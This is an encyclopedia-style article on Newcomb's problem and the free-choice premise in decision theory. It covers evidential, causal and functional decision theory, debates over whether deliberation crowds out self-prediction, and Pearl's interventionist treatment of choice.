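# Free choice in decision theory: whether an agent's act is fixed by its decision theory, its predictor or its environment

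## The premise of free choice and the three things said to overrule it

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among possible acts. A predictor forecasts what the agent will do, sets her possible rewards according to the forecast, and then lets her choose. William Newcomb, a theoretical physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, devised the problem. The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to his colleagues in a 1969 essay, and philosophers have disagreed about the answer ever since. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) discusses the essay's lessons.

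Arguments about the problem often assume, without saying so, that the agent can take any of the available acts, whatever her decision procedure is and whatever the predictor forecast. (A decision procedure is the process, in a brain or a program, that turns beliefs and goals into an act.) Some recent theories of rational choice deny this free-choice premise, or apply it to something other than the act.

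### The boxes and the two answers

The agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Yesterday a very reliable predictor forecast her choice. He put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. She knows all this, and knows that nothing she does today can causally affect what he did yesterday.

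| | Predictor expected one box (million in the opaque box) | Predictor expected both boxes (opaque box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick set out the two classic arguments again in 1974, in comments on readers' letters that Gardner published in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a column in *Scientific American*. The first argument is that someone who takes only the opaque box will almost certainly find the million there, while someone who takes both will almost certainly get $1,000, so the agent should take one box. The second, the dominance argument, is that the million is already either in the box or not, and in either column of the table two-boxing yields $1,000 more, so the agent should take both.

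Nozick asked his readers only to imagine "enormous confidence" in the predictor. Later writers usually supply a number, and the philosopher Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, has the agent 99% confident that the forecast is right, whichever act she takes. Weighting each payoff by its probability given the act yields:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

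The predictor need not be nearly this accurate. Many of the magazine's readers did the same calculation and found that the two acts have equal expected value at an accuracy of 50.05%.

The other calculation ignores what the act would indicate about the forecast. Let *p* be the agent's probability, before she chooses, that the million is in the box. Since her choice cannot alter the contents, she uses the same *p* for both acts:

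- One box: *p* × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000 = *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing comes out exactly $1,000 ahead whatever *p* is. Some correspondents accused two-boxers of trying to outwit the predictor. Nozick replied that the two-boxer believes she will leave with only $1,000 and still thinks it best to take both boxes. Of the first 148 readers who wrote in with a solution, 89 preferred one box and 37 preferred two. Five proposed some form of cheating, 13 thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, and four held that such a predictor could not exist.

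### Four decision theories

A decision theory is a general standard for judging which choice is rational. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), one should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Its followers use the first calculation, because learning that one had taken a single box would be strong evidence that one is a millionaire.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. Its followers use the second calculation, because taking the transparent box causes a gain of $1,000 and neither act affects whether the million is in the other box.

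*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposed a third standard, functional decision theory (FDT). An agent who follows FDT chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision function wherever anyone computes or models that function, including in the predictor's head. She calculates the same expected values as under EDT, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, and therefore takes one box. Her reasoning differs from EDT's because she ignores any correlation between her act and the world that does not depend on her decision function's output.

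Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai sketched in a 2009 blog post, is a close relative of FDT. Under UDT, an agent should follow the policy that looks best before she takes any observation into account. Her later observations determine which part of the policy applies, but give her no reason to revise it.

An act is what the agent does on one occasion, while a policy is a rule that assigns an act to every observation she might make. Suppose a lamp glows red or green before she chooses. She has two possible acts but four possible policies: take one box whatever the colour, take both whatever the colour, take one on red and both on green, or the reverse. In the ordinary Newcomb problem she observes nothing that could make a difference, so choosing a policy is equivalent to choosing an act. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that ranks policies, but they present one that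 ranks acts because they think the two differ only in certain dilemmas with several agents.

### What the premise asserts

"The agent can take either option" sounds like one claim. It contains at least three:

- (a) Each act on the list is within the agent's power.
- (b) Each act is within her power whatever decision procedure she runs.
- (c) Each act is within her power whatever the predictor forecast, and the forecast would have been the same had she acted otherwise.

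Decision theorists usually build claim (a) into their definitions. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells take an agent's options to be the propositions she can make true by choosing, so an act outside her power would not be an option. They then identify options with decisions, because they hold that an agent must be certain she will carry out an option if she decides on it.

Claim (b) matters when an agent knows what sort of chooser she is. Pruss (2025), in *An instability in Newcomb one-boxing*, imagines an agent who knows that she has a one-boxer's character and that the predictor is accurate but fallible. She can infer that the opaque box is full. Pruss concludes that she should take both boxes, even though she expects that she won't, and he compares her to people who foresee their own weakness of will. His advice makes sense only if someone with a one-boxer's character can still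 take both boxes. It also relies on claim (c), because the million must stay in the opaque box if she does.

FDT leaves less room for (b). Yudkowsky and Soares treat the agent's procedure as a fixed mathematical function, which cannot return two different outputs for one input. Their agent asks what would follow if this same procedure reached another conclusion, which is, strictly speaking, impossible. Schwarz, a philosopher critical of FDT, sees no need to suppose the impossible. The agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses a given act in this problem. This is possible because such agents could exist, though some of them would not follow FDT. Schwarz would therefore let the agent's allegiance to FDT vary between suppositions, while Yudkowsky and Soares hold it fixed.

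### Why the dominance argument needs claim (c)

Nozick's two arguments sort the same four payoffs differently. If the columns of the table are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", two-boxing pays $1,000 in the first and $1,001,000 in the second, while one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and $0. Neither act is better in both columns, so neither dominates. The dominance argument therefore needs a reason to sort the payoffs by the contents of the box instead.

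Spencer and Wells illustrate the difficulty with an example adapted from the philosopher James Joyce. An extortionist in a car park credibly offers to leave a moviegoer's windshield alone if she pays $10 and threatens to smash it if she doesn't. Whether the windshield ends up broken or whole, she would rather not have paid, so refusing dominates paying. Yet refusing is foolish, since a new windshield costs $1,000. The dominance reasoning fails because it compares the two acts within a single state of the windshield, when that state would have been different had she acted differently. According to Spencer and Wells, a cell in a decision table gives the true value of an act the agent did not take only if the cell's state would still have obtained had she taken it.

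For Newcomb's problem, this condition is the second half of claim (c). If the agent takes one box and finds a million, the two-boxer tells her that she would have had $1,001,000 by taking both. That is true only if the predictor would still have filled the box. The first half of (c) matters because Spencer and Wells require every state to be compatible with every option before a dominance test is applied. If a forecast of one-boxing ruled out two-boxing, the $1,001,000 cell would describe an impossible outcome.

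Causal decision theorists defend the condition by restricting dominance to states that the agent knows she cannot influence. This rules out dominance reasoning about the windshield but allows it about the opaque box. They commonly pair the restriction with a "non-backtracking" reading of counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened had something been different. On this reading, one judges what would have followed from another act by keeping the past as it was until the act, or shortly before it, and letting events run on from there. Kment's derivation of the $1,000 margin relies on this reading.

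Nozick supported the same conclusion with a story about inheritance. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene that kills in middle age and also inclines people to scholarship. The son would prefer an academic career, but choosing one would be evidence that he has the gene, so he decides to play professional baseball. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild", because the choice of career cannot change who the father was. The story shows that a correlation between act and state is not enough to defeat dominance. It gives less support to the idea that a forecast resembles a gene. Nozick warned against settling a hard case by pointing to an easy one that looks similar, and the two cases differ because the predictor made the forecast by working out what the agent would choose, while nobody determined the son's paternity that way.

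John Martin Fischer argued that two-boxers do not need (c). He thought they could grant that the forecast would have been different had the agent chosen differently, and still rely on dominance. Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, replied that this argument fails, and described the view Fischer was challenging as the usual one. The usual view seems right, because once the two-boxer concedes that the box would have been empty had she taken both, she can no longer say that taking both would have left her richer. *Two-boxing is irrational* holds that only the aim of getting more than one would by one-boxing could justify a person who has already decided to take both boxes, and argues that this aim is not intelligible.

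Claim (c) may also not be enough to establish what a rational agent should do. Spencer and Wells are two-boxers who reject the causal dominance principle. In their main example, a reliable predictor called the Frustrater splits $100 between boxes A and B, and an envelope holds $40. If he expects the agent to take one of the boxes, he puts all the money in the other. If he expects her to take the envelope, he puts $50 in each box. The agent's causal expected values for the two boxes must add up to $100, so at least one box has an expected value of $50 or more, and CDT rules out the envelope. Spencer and Wells think she should take it anyway, and they rework the case into a counterexample to causal dominance. They defend two-boxing in Newcomb's problem with a different principle, which connects rational choice with guidance and with what an act would in fact yield.

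### Power over the act without a fixed forecast

An agent can be able to perform each of the acts open to her even if the forecast would have been different had she chosen differently. Suppose a friend who knows a woman's habits orders coffee for her before she arrives. The woman was able to have tea that day. It may also be true that if she had been going to want tea, her friend would have foreseen it and ordered tea. The friend's foresight does not take away her ability to have tea.

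A much older dispute bears on this question. In *Incompatibilism and the Fixity of the Past*, Tognazzini and Fischer trace back to Origen a style of argument on which the past, because it is over, threatens anyone's freedom to do otherwise. Fischer's version includes a principle he calls the Fixity of the Past. Roughly, a person can do something only if she does it in some possible world with the same past as ours. A philosopher who denies this principle can say that the agent is able to take both boxes, even though the predictor foresaw it in every world where she does so. Claim (a) then holds and claim (c) fails. Fischer has argued that denying the principle leads to absurd conclusions about practical reasoning, but Mackie (2021), in *Ability, relevant possibilities, and the fixity of the past*, argues that it does not.

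### Three candidates for what settles the act

People who doubt the free-choice premise usually think that the agent's decision theory, the predictor or the environment determines what she does. "Slave" is a convenient label for each of these worries, though it is not an established term.

An agent would be a slave of her decision theory if she could do only what it prescribes. If her procedure implements CDT, she takes both boxes, and she cannot take just one even if reminded that one-boxers get rich. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a decision function to a calculator adding 6288 and 1048, which shows 7336 if it works. This is an objection to claim (b), and it applies only where the procedure actually implements the theory. A person who merely believes in CDT may lose her nerve and take one box. Yudkowsky and Soares add that having no say in which procedure she runs does not mean an agent has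 no say in what she does, since she chooses by running that procedure.

An agent would be a slave of the predictor if she had no alternative once the forecast exists, because her act must match it. Some of Nozick's correspondents argued that nearly certain prediction excludes free will, and with it genuine choice, although the problem tells the agent to choose. Nozick found this hard to sustain, because the acts being predicted appear to be her choices. In his story the predictor is a visitor from another planet who measures people's brains first, so the forecast depends on the agent and does not control her. Isaac Asimov wrote in that he would take both boxes as a vote for free will, even though he was a determinist and expected to find the second box empty. Taking both boxes would do little to answer this worry, since a correctly predicted two-boxer matches the forecast just as a one-boxer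 does.

The environment here means the past, the laws of nature and the agent's surroundings. An agent would be a slave of it if these left only one act possible, so that deliberation merely revealed which. Determinism says that the past and the laws together fix everything that happens, including acts. Kment notes that if determinism is true, no possible world with our past and laws contains a different act. The blog post *Decisions are not about changing the world* fully accepts this picture and describes making a decision as the experience of discovering which possible world is actual. With a perfect predictor, there are then only two worlds to discover, a rich one-boxer's and a poor two-boxer's. On this view even claim (a) is in doubt, at least if an act is in an agent's power only when the agent could have performed it given the actual past and laws.

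Nozick treated the predictor and determinism as separate worries, though they are often raised together. An uncaused act might still be predictable if it caused the earlier forecast by backward causation, or if the predictor could somehow see ahead in time. Conversely, events might be determined by laws that no one could compute, so that prediction would fail. He also suggested a way to make determinism less troubling. People do not usually mind that facts cause their beliefs, and they tend to think that knowledge requires it. They might mind less that facts cause their acts if those facts include the fact that one act would be better than another. Nozick offered this only as a hint, and he saw that it is much less comforting when a person acts wrongly.

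## Whether deliberating requires seeing one's options as open

The free-choice premise is appealing partly because of what choosing is like. Someone deciding between one box and two seems to have to regard both as things she might do. Kant held that people act "under the Idea of Freedom", and some decision theorists defend a similar but more precise thesis, that an agent cannot rationally hold a probability that she will do something while she is deciding whether to do it. The philosopher Isaac Levi's slogan for this is "deliberation crowds out prediction".

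In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz (2002) distinguishes a weak and a strong version of the thesis and argues against the strong one. Under the weak version, a chooser does not give any of her options a probability of zero or one, while under the strong version she gives them no probabilities at all. Most defenders apply the thesis only to the chooser's own probabilities for the choice at hand. They allow a diner to think it 70% likely that she will order fish next Friday, and they allow the waiter to assign a probability to what she is about to order now.

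### A decision model without probabilities for acts

Wolfgang Spohn proposed the strong thesis in the 1970s as a rule for building decision models. A decision model represents the agent's own view of her options, how likely the various states of the world are, and how valuable the outcomes are. Spohn holds that it must not include probabilities for the acts she is choosing among. His main argument, restated in *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will*, is parsimony. The agent can take any of her options, and she works out which is best and takes it. Spohn knows of no decision rule that uses an act's own probability to evaluate that act. Even EDT uses only the probabilities of outcomes given each act. Once the agent has found the best act, she can easily predict that she will do it, but that prediction results from her decision and doesn't help her make it.

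Spohn then argues that if acts have no probabilities in a decision model, they have no causes in it either. He represents a decision as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each variable's probabilities depend on its causes. The diagram cannot show an act without probabilities as depending on anything, so no arrow points to it. The argument needs a theory that derives causal relations from probabilities, and Spohn acknowledges that others may contest the one he uses.

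Spohn thinks acts are uncaused only from the agent's own point of view, and that it would be silly to claim they have no causes at all. An observer can correctly describe the agent's deliberation as causing her act, and may even find that everything she does is determined. As soon as the agent starts thinking about what might cause her to act, Spohn says, she has taken up the observer's point of view. He treats neither view as more basic. People try to follow norms of rational choice and partly succeed, so an observer who ignored those norms could not fully explain what people do.

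Gaifman (1999), in *Self reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, derives the same restrictions from a general ban on circularity in choice, which he models on the principles that Russell and others adopted to deal with logical paradoxes.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, also defends the strong thesis, but he starts from something weaker than either of Rabinowicz's versions. He requires only that each option be a "serious possibility" for the agent, meaning that nothing she is absolutely certain of rules it out. An option with probability zero can meet this requirement. For example, the share of heads in an endless series of fair coin tosses will settle at one half with probability one, yet a person can accept this without ruling out a series that never settles. On Levi's view, if the agent is absolutely certain that she will not perform an act, she cannot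 choose it, even though it might still be within her causal power.

### Betting on one's own act

Decision theorists often define a person's probabilities by the bets she would accept. Suppose a ticket pays $200 if it rains. If $90 is the most she would pay for the ticket and the least she would sell it for, her probability of rain is 90/200, or 0.45. Spohn and Levi argue that this method fails for bets on what she is about to do.

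Rabinowicz reconstructs Spohn's argument with an example. An agent prefers act B to act A, but any bonus of more than 4 for doing A would reverse her preference. A bet on A that costs 10 and pays 15 would leave her 5 better off, so she should take it and do A. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 offers the same odds but gains her only 2, so she should decline. Her response depends on the size of the gain rather than the odds, so it reveals no probability for A. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, make the point in terms of Frank Ramsey's theory of belief, from which the betting method comes. A bet on one's own present act is an extra reward for performing it, so whether someone accepts it may indicate what she wants but not what she expects.

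Levi uses bets to argue that probabilities for acts would leave a theory of rational choice with no options to rule out. Suppose an agent prefers *a* to *b*, and a bookmaker offers her a ticket that pays a sum *S* if she does *a*. Doing *a* is up to her, so she can buy the ticket and be sure of collecting. She should therefore be willing to pay any price up to *S*, so her betting rate for *a* is one. If betting rates are probabilities, she is certain that she will do *a*. Then *b* is not a serious possibility, and by Levi's requirement it is not an option. The same reasoning rules out every inferior act, so any option an agent had would already be rational. Levi avoids this result, which he calls vacuity, by denying that she has probabilities for her acts.

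Rabinowicz objects that an agent who buys the ticket at price *S* gains nothing if she does *a* and loses *S* if she doesn't, so she should refuse it if she has any doubt that she will do *a*. She may be willing to buy the ticket and do *a* without being willing to buy the ticket alone. Similarly, a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle may be ready to change lanes and accelerate, but he will not want to accelerate if he doubts that he will change lanes. Levi replies that buying the ticket and doing *a* is one of her options, which rules out such doubts. But this shows only that she can be sure of carrying out the combination if she chooses it, not that she is sure of choosing it.

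Rabinowicz grants that ordinary bets cannot measure a chooser's probabilities for her present options, because offering a bet changes what she is likely to do. He concludes that her probabilities differ from her betting rates in this case. This seems better than concluding that she has no such probabilities, since a quantity can exist even if measuring it changes it, as when a thermometer warms a drop of water.

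He also answers Spohn's argument from parsimony. Even if probabilities for acts were useless in choosing, they might do no harm, and an agent who had them before deliberating would need a reason to discard them. They might also be useful, since she can save effort by giving little thought to an unattractive option she is unlikely to take. And they help explain why some people cannot settle on a choice. In a well-known example, a man must go to Damascus or Aleppo and believes that Death has predicted where he will be. The more he inclines towards Damascus, the more likely it seems that Death is waiting there, and so the better Aleppo looks. Once he inclines towards Aleppo, Damascus starts to look better for the same reason.

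### Hájek's rebuttals and two replies

Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects the arguments from agency, vacuity and betting, along with several from decision theory, and adds that the strong thesis has unwelcome consequences. Suppose a woman thinks in the afternoon that she is 50% likely to choose red wine with dinner. According to the thesis, this probability vanishes when she starts to deliberate, and a new one appears when she has decided. Neither change is a response to evidence, as the usual Bayesian account requires. Deliberators would lose other probabilities too. If a man is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, he cannot have a probability that she will worry. Hájek also finds it strange that onlookers can estimate how likely someone is to choose an option when she cannot, since she usually has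 better evidence than they do.

The argument from agency is that a person who predicts her own choice treats herself as something other than an agent. Hájek replies that a bookmaker can take bets on what she will do without disrespecting her agency, so it is hard to see why she would disrespect it by estimating the same probabilities herself.

Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, accepts that Hájek defeats many of the arguments but thinks he misses the best version of the view because he concentrates on easy choices such as wine. She compares two would-be marathon runners, adapting cases from the philosopher Berislav Marušić. One has kept about 30% of her past exercise resolutions, so she has a 30% chance of sticking to her training. The other will certainly train, but must win her place in a lottery that gives her a 30% chance. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both, but the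 runners should think about their chances differently, because the first can decide to keep training and the second cannot decide to win the lottery. If the first runner treats her 30% as the second treats hers, she is mistaken about what is up to her, and the mistake may cause her to fail. Vavova adds that the bookmaker also ignores the first runner's agency, but harmlessly, since he is not deciding whether she should train.

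This defence gives up much of what Spohn and Levi wanted, because Vavova thinks a chooser still has probabilities for her own acts. A smoker who wants to quit should know how often people fail, so that she can pick a good time and find support. But deliberating changes how such figures bear on her thinking, and so Vavova says that deliberation "complicates" prediction. She leaves the details open, but one of her suggestions is that the first runner may be more confident of succeeding than her track record warrants. This would break a standard rule that one's confidence should match the known chances.

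Liu and Price (2019) say in *Heart of DARCness* that some of the apparent disagreement is only about words. They answer Hájek's worry about gaps in an agent's probabilities with the example of a detective, Marple, who was 75% sure before lunch that the butler did it. Over lunch she learned something new, and she is still working out what it means. Reporting her as 75% sure would be misleading, and she has not yet reached another figure. Such gaps occur whenever updating takes time. One could also say that she keeps her 75% until she replaces it, and Liu and Price think the choice of description matters little. The word "agent" can likewise be used more or less broadly. If a phone in a guest's pocket can predict whether she will order toast, then the guest and phone, counted together as one agent, have a probability for her order while she is still deciding.

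Liu and Price also defend a version of the thesis, because they think it reflects a real phenomenon. They take their account of it from the philosopher Richard Moran, who calls it transparency. A man asked whether he believes it is raining thinks about the weather, not his own mind. Similarly, a person who is deciding answers the question "What will I do?" by considering what to do, and sets aside evidence about her habits. Liu and Price find the same idea in James Joyce, who presents himself as an opponent of Levi. Joyce lets an agent's confidence that she will decide on an act change as she deliberates, but he regards such beliefs as self-fulfilling and so allows her to ignore any evidence she had about what she was likely to do.

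### Being certain of a choice and still making it

Hieronymi (2026), in a draft of *Prediction and Decision* dated 20 April, argues that people answer different questions when they predict and when they decide, but do not do so from different standpoints. A tennis player who asks whether she will lose considers evidence, such as her opponent's strength. When she asks whether to lose, she considers reasons for throwing the match. Answering one question does not answer the other, but she can use both answers together. For example, she might throw the match because she expects to lose anyway and wants to save her strength.

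Hieronymi's main distinction is between an outcome that is certain and one that is impervious to a person's decisions. Deliberation is pointless when the outcome is impervious, whether or not it is certain. Everyone will die someday whatever they decide, so it makes no sense to deliberate about whether to die someday, though people should plan around their deaths. Similarly, if someone has a genetic condition with a 30% chance of becoming a terminal illness, and nothing she does will alter that chance, she has just as little reason to deliberate about preventing the illness, even though the outcome is uncertain. Conversely, a woman may be certain that she will accept a job because she knows what she cares about and how she reasons. Whether she takes the job still depends on her decision, so it would be foolish to wait for it to happen without deciding.

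| | Depends on her decision | Impervious to her decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | Accepting a job she knows she will accept | Dying someday |
| Uncertain | Accepting a job she is torn about | Developing the genetic illness |

Hieronymi thinks a chooser need only believe that what happens depends on her decision. She can believe this and still be certain what will happen, because she is certain how she will decide. An opponent might object that she has to see two possible futures, and that she cannot regard the future as both open and certain. Hieronymi thinks this objection confuses two senses of "open". A decision answers a yes-or-no question, so in choosing one answer the agent rules out the other. She need not seriously imagine the answer she rejects, just as someone who works out that twice two is four need not imagine that it isn't.

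The opponent could also suspect that the woman is certain about the job only because she has, in effect, already decided to take it. To rule this out, Hieronymi describes two people who rely on someone else's prediction. The first trusts a close friend's prediction that she will adopt a child, although she does not yet see the reasons that will persuade her. The second struggles to keep up a morning walk and pays neuroscientists to ensure, through a chip in her brain, that she decides to go every day at 7:30. One cold morning she wakes early, looks at the weather and her warm coffee, and decides to stay on the couch, but she remains confident that the scientists will somehow change her mind by 7:30. At 7:30 she thinks "eh, fine" and decides to go.

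Levi could accept most of this story, since he allows that people can predict their future choices, and at seven o'clock the woman's decision to walk is still in the future. But he would have to say that at 7:30 she either loses her confidence in the scientists or has no real choice to make. Hieronymi thinks it is neither natural nor necessary to suppose that the woman loses confidence. Hieronymi doesn't prove that the woman stays confident, but the burden of proof seems to fall on Levi, because changing her mind doesn't require the woman to forget what she paid for.

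On Hieronymi's account, predicting one's own choice causes trouble only when a person expects to decide in a way she would not want to. Even then, she may sometimes use the prediction. Stephen White's *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) also argues against a blanket ban on using such predictions, and Hieronymi discusses his example of Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets. If Pierre betrays a friend's secret today to impress people, reasoning that he would let it slip eventually, he is exploiting his own weakness. But if he reveals it today because he would otherwise reveal it when it would hurt his friend far more, he may be making the best of that weakness. People who learn a prediction and set out to defy it raise a different problem from Hieronymi's walker, who goes along with hers.

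### From an open choice to a fixed forecast

If Levi is right, a chooser must believe that each of her options is a serious possibility, but that belief can be false. A woman who does not know that her front door is locked can deliberate about whether to go out. The requirement therefore gives a deliberator at most a reason to assume claim (a), that each act on the list is within her power. If Hieronymi is right, a deliberator may not need to assume even that. The walker makes a decision at 7:30, although she believes that the scientists have ensured what she will decide.

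Claim (c), that the forecast would have been the same had she acted otherwise, does not follow from either view. An agent in Newcomb's problem who is certain that the predictor never errs sees only two possible outcomes, one-boxing with a full box and two-boxing with an empty one. Both acts are still serious possibilities for her, as Levi requires, but she does not hold the forecast constant between them. She could likewise suppose that whichever act she performs, earlier events will have led up to it. A two-boxer can still insist that the million would have stayed in the box, but she needs an argument about counterfactuals to show it.

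The strong thesis is a problem for two-boxers who rely on CDT's calculation, which starts from the agent's probability that the million is in the box. Suppose an agent is 99% confident that she will do whatever the predictor forecast, and let *q* be her probability that he forecast one-boxing. The probability that she will take one box is then 0.99*q* + 0.01(1 − *q*), which is 0.794 if *q* is 0.8. So if she may not assign a probability to her act, she may not assign one to the forecast either. Levi concludes that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem, and that the thesis counts against both CDT and the standard form of EDT. Rabinowicz thinks that EDT could be repaired, because it needs only the probabilities of outcomes given each act. The dominance argument needs no particular probability for the million, but it does need claim (c).

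Spohn's principle comes closer to supporting (c). If no arrows point to the act, then the act is evidence only about its effects, and yesterday's forecast is equally likely whichever act the agent considers. But the forecast is independent of the act because the model omits the act's causes, including the traits that the predictor studied. An observer who included those traits would model them as a common cause of the act and the forecast. Spohn later let the agent take such causes into account. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), he uses richer models that represent how an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause her acts, and argues that causal decision theorists should take one box.

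## Treating a choice as an intervention from outside

Spohn's early models leave out the causes of the agent's act. Many causal decision theorists now include those causes in a diagram, but disregard their influence on the act when working out what would follow from each option. The computer scientist Judea Pearl did much to develop this method, and he calls setting a variable in this way an intervention. The method builds claim (c), that the forecast would have been the same had the agent acted otherwise, into the calculation.

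### Cutting the arrow into the act

In a simple graph of Newcomb's problem, the agent's character, meaning her standing disposition to take one box or two, causes both the forecast and the act:

- character → forecast → contents of the opaque box → payoff
- character → act → payoff

No arrow joins the forecast to the act, so the two are correlated only because they have a common cause.

Multiplying the probability of each variable given its direct causes gives the probability of any combination of values. Leaving aside the contents and the payoff, which follow from the rest:

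P(character, forecast, act) = P(character) × P(forecast | character) × P(act | character)

Pearl writes do(act) for an intervention that sets the act. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) defines the operator as dropping the term for the variable that it sets:

P(character, forecast | do(act)) = P(character) × P(forecast | character)

In the diagram, this removes the arrow from character to act.

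Suppose that half of all agents have a one-boxer's character, that everyone acts in character, and that the predictor reads character correctly 99% of the time. If an agent takes one box, she must have a one-boxer's character, so the probability that the predictor forecast one-boxing is 0.99. If she takes both, the probability is 0.01. But if an intervention makes her take one box, her act is no evidence about her character. The chance that she has a one-boxer's character therefore stays at one half, and the probability of a one-boxing forecast is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.5. The probability is the same if an intervention makes her take both boxes.

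| | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a one-boxing forecast, given the act | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Probability of a one-boxing forecast, given do(act) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected payoff, given the act | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Expected payoff, given do(act) | $500,000 | $501,000 |

As in CDT's earlier calculation, the $1,000 margin in the bottom row does not depend on how many people are one-boxers. Yudkowsky and Soares give the general rule that Pearl's operator preserves a correlation between the act and another variable only if, according to the graph, the act causes that correlation.

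Oddly, the calculation implies that the predictor, who is right about 99% of people, has only an even chance of being right about an agent who intervenes. The blog post *Decision theory* describes the same assumption in a program that chooses by setting its own action in such a graph. The programmer has to give the program a probability for the forecast that does not vary with what it actually chooses.

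Pearl thinks agents should always calculate in this way. *Causation and Decision Theory* (Pearl 2021) warns that people who treated their acts as evidence would avoid the doctor to lower the probability that they were seriously ill. His slides for a talk, *Simpson's Paradox, Actions, Decisions, and Free Will*, show the same act twice, as a "compelled act" with an arrow leading into it and as a "free act" without one. He does not believe that free acts really lack causes. He calls free will an illusion, and asks how the mind produces it and what use it might have in computation.

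The doctor example shows that an agent should sometimes ignore a correlation. People mostly see doctors because they feel ill, so the figures are weak evidence about someone who stays at home to improve her odds. It is less clear that an agent facing Newcomb's predictor can ignore the predictor's record in the same way, since that record comes from forecasting people who were deliberating about the same boxes.

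### One rule and two views of choice

Meek and Glymour (1994), in *Conditioning and Intervening*, used these graphs to argue that the two sides in the Newcomb debate had misunderstood their disagreement. On their account, both sides can follow EDT's rule and pick the option that makes good outcomes most probable. They disagree "about whether an action is an intervention", and so about whether the agent should apply the rule by supposing that she takes one box or that she intervenes to take one box.

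Meek and Glymour represent an intervention as an additional cause of the act, which comes from outside the rest of the graph:

- character → act ← intervention

Meek and Glymour then appeal to a standard axiom of causal modelling, the causal Markov condition. Roughly, it allows two variables to be correlated only if one causes the other, they share a cause, or they both cause something whose value is already known. None of these conditions holds for the intervention and the forecast, so the intervention is no evidence about the forecast. An agent who thinks she is intervening therefore takes both boxes, even though she follows EDT's rule, while one who thinks she is not intervening takes one box. They do not say which agent is right.

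Their procedure differs slightly from Pearl's, because they condition on an event while he modifies the graph. Huber argues in *Intervening is Conditioning* that the probabilities after an intervention can count as conditional probabilities, which would make the difference less important. *Diagnostic Preliminaries to Applying a Decision Theory* (2014) reaches a similar diagnosis of the dispute without relying on this procedure. It holds that no decision theory can give a verdict without assumptions about the "degrees of freedom" in the situation, and that EDT and CDT identify these differently.

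If Meek and Glymour are right, two-boxing depends on a belief that the agent has about herself. Stern points out in *The Chances of Choices* that Newcomb's problem gives her no reason to hold this belief. She knows that the predictor reliably forecasts people's choices, and nothing suggests that she is an exception. According to Stern, a two-boxer could reply that a choice is genuine only if it is independent of the other factors in the model, and that standards of rationality apply only to genuine choices. The agent should then admit that she is probably not making a genuine choice, but choose as if she were. This reply makes the free-choice premise a condition for receiving advice. It also asks her to plan for a case that she thinks unlikely and ignore the one she expects, in which taking both boxes will leave her with $1,000.

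In *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, Hitchcock (2015) revisits Meek and Glymour's proposal and extends it to "exotic" decisions, such as those of agents with crystal balls or the ability to travel in time. He defends "causal decision metatheory", the view that people debating a decision problem should use causal models to state explicitly the causal structure they assume and the question they are asking.

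Exotic decisions matter here because an intervention can be evidence about something it does not cause. In *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, Stern traces this to common effects. Suppose Fiona gets food poisoning after eating at two restaurants with separate suppliers. If she learns that lunch was safe, she should become more suspicious of dinner, although neither meal affected the other. Stern applies the same reasoning to choice in *Correlation, Causation, and Choice*. An oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Either smoking or a genetic condition could cause this, and the baby's prospects are better if the cause is smoking. Even if her decision to smoke has no causes in the graph, it would be evidence that the baby lacks the condition, because smoking would also explain the low weight. A causal decision theorist will still tell her not to smoke if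 she dislikes it at all, since smoking cannot change the baby's genes.

### Agents who are unsure whether they intervene

Stern (2019) argues in *Decision and Intervention* that agents can reasonably be unsure whether they are intervening. Suppose a predictor is right 95% of the time, and all his errors come from ten people in every hundred who have a freedom that no earlier cause can override. If none of the ten knows she has this freedom, each of the hundred should be 10% confident that her decision is an intervention. But the predictor's errors alone do not justify this uncertainty. If he errs only when the air pressure fluctuates, his mistakes have nothing to do with the agent's choice, and she should be certain that she is not intervening.

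The obvious way to handle her uncertainty is to average the two calculations. As an illustration, take the payoffs used so far, let *p* be her probability that the million is in the box, and let *q* be her confidence that her act is an intervention:

- One box: *q* × $1,000,000*p* + (1 − *q*) × $990,000
- Both boxes: *q* × ($1,000,000*p* + $1,000) + (1 − *q*) × $11,000

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves 979,000 − 980,000*q*, so one-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever *q* is below about 0.999. An agent who is 99% sure that she is intervening should still take one box, because two-boxing gains her only $1,000 if she is right and loses her an expected $979,000 if she is wrong.

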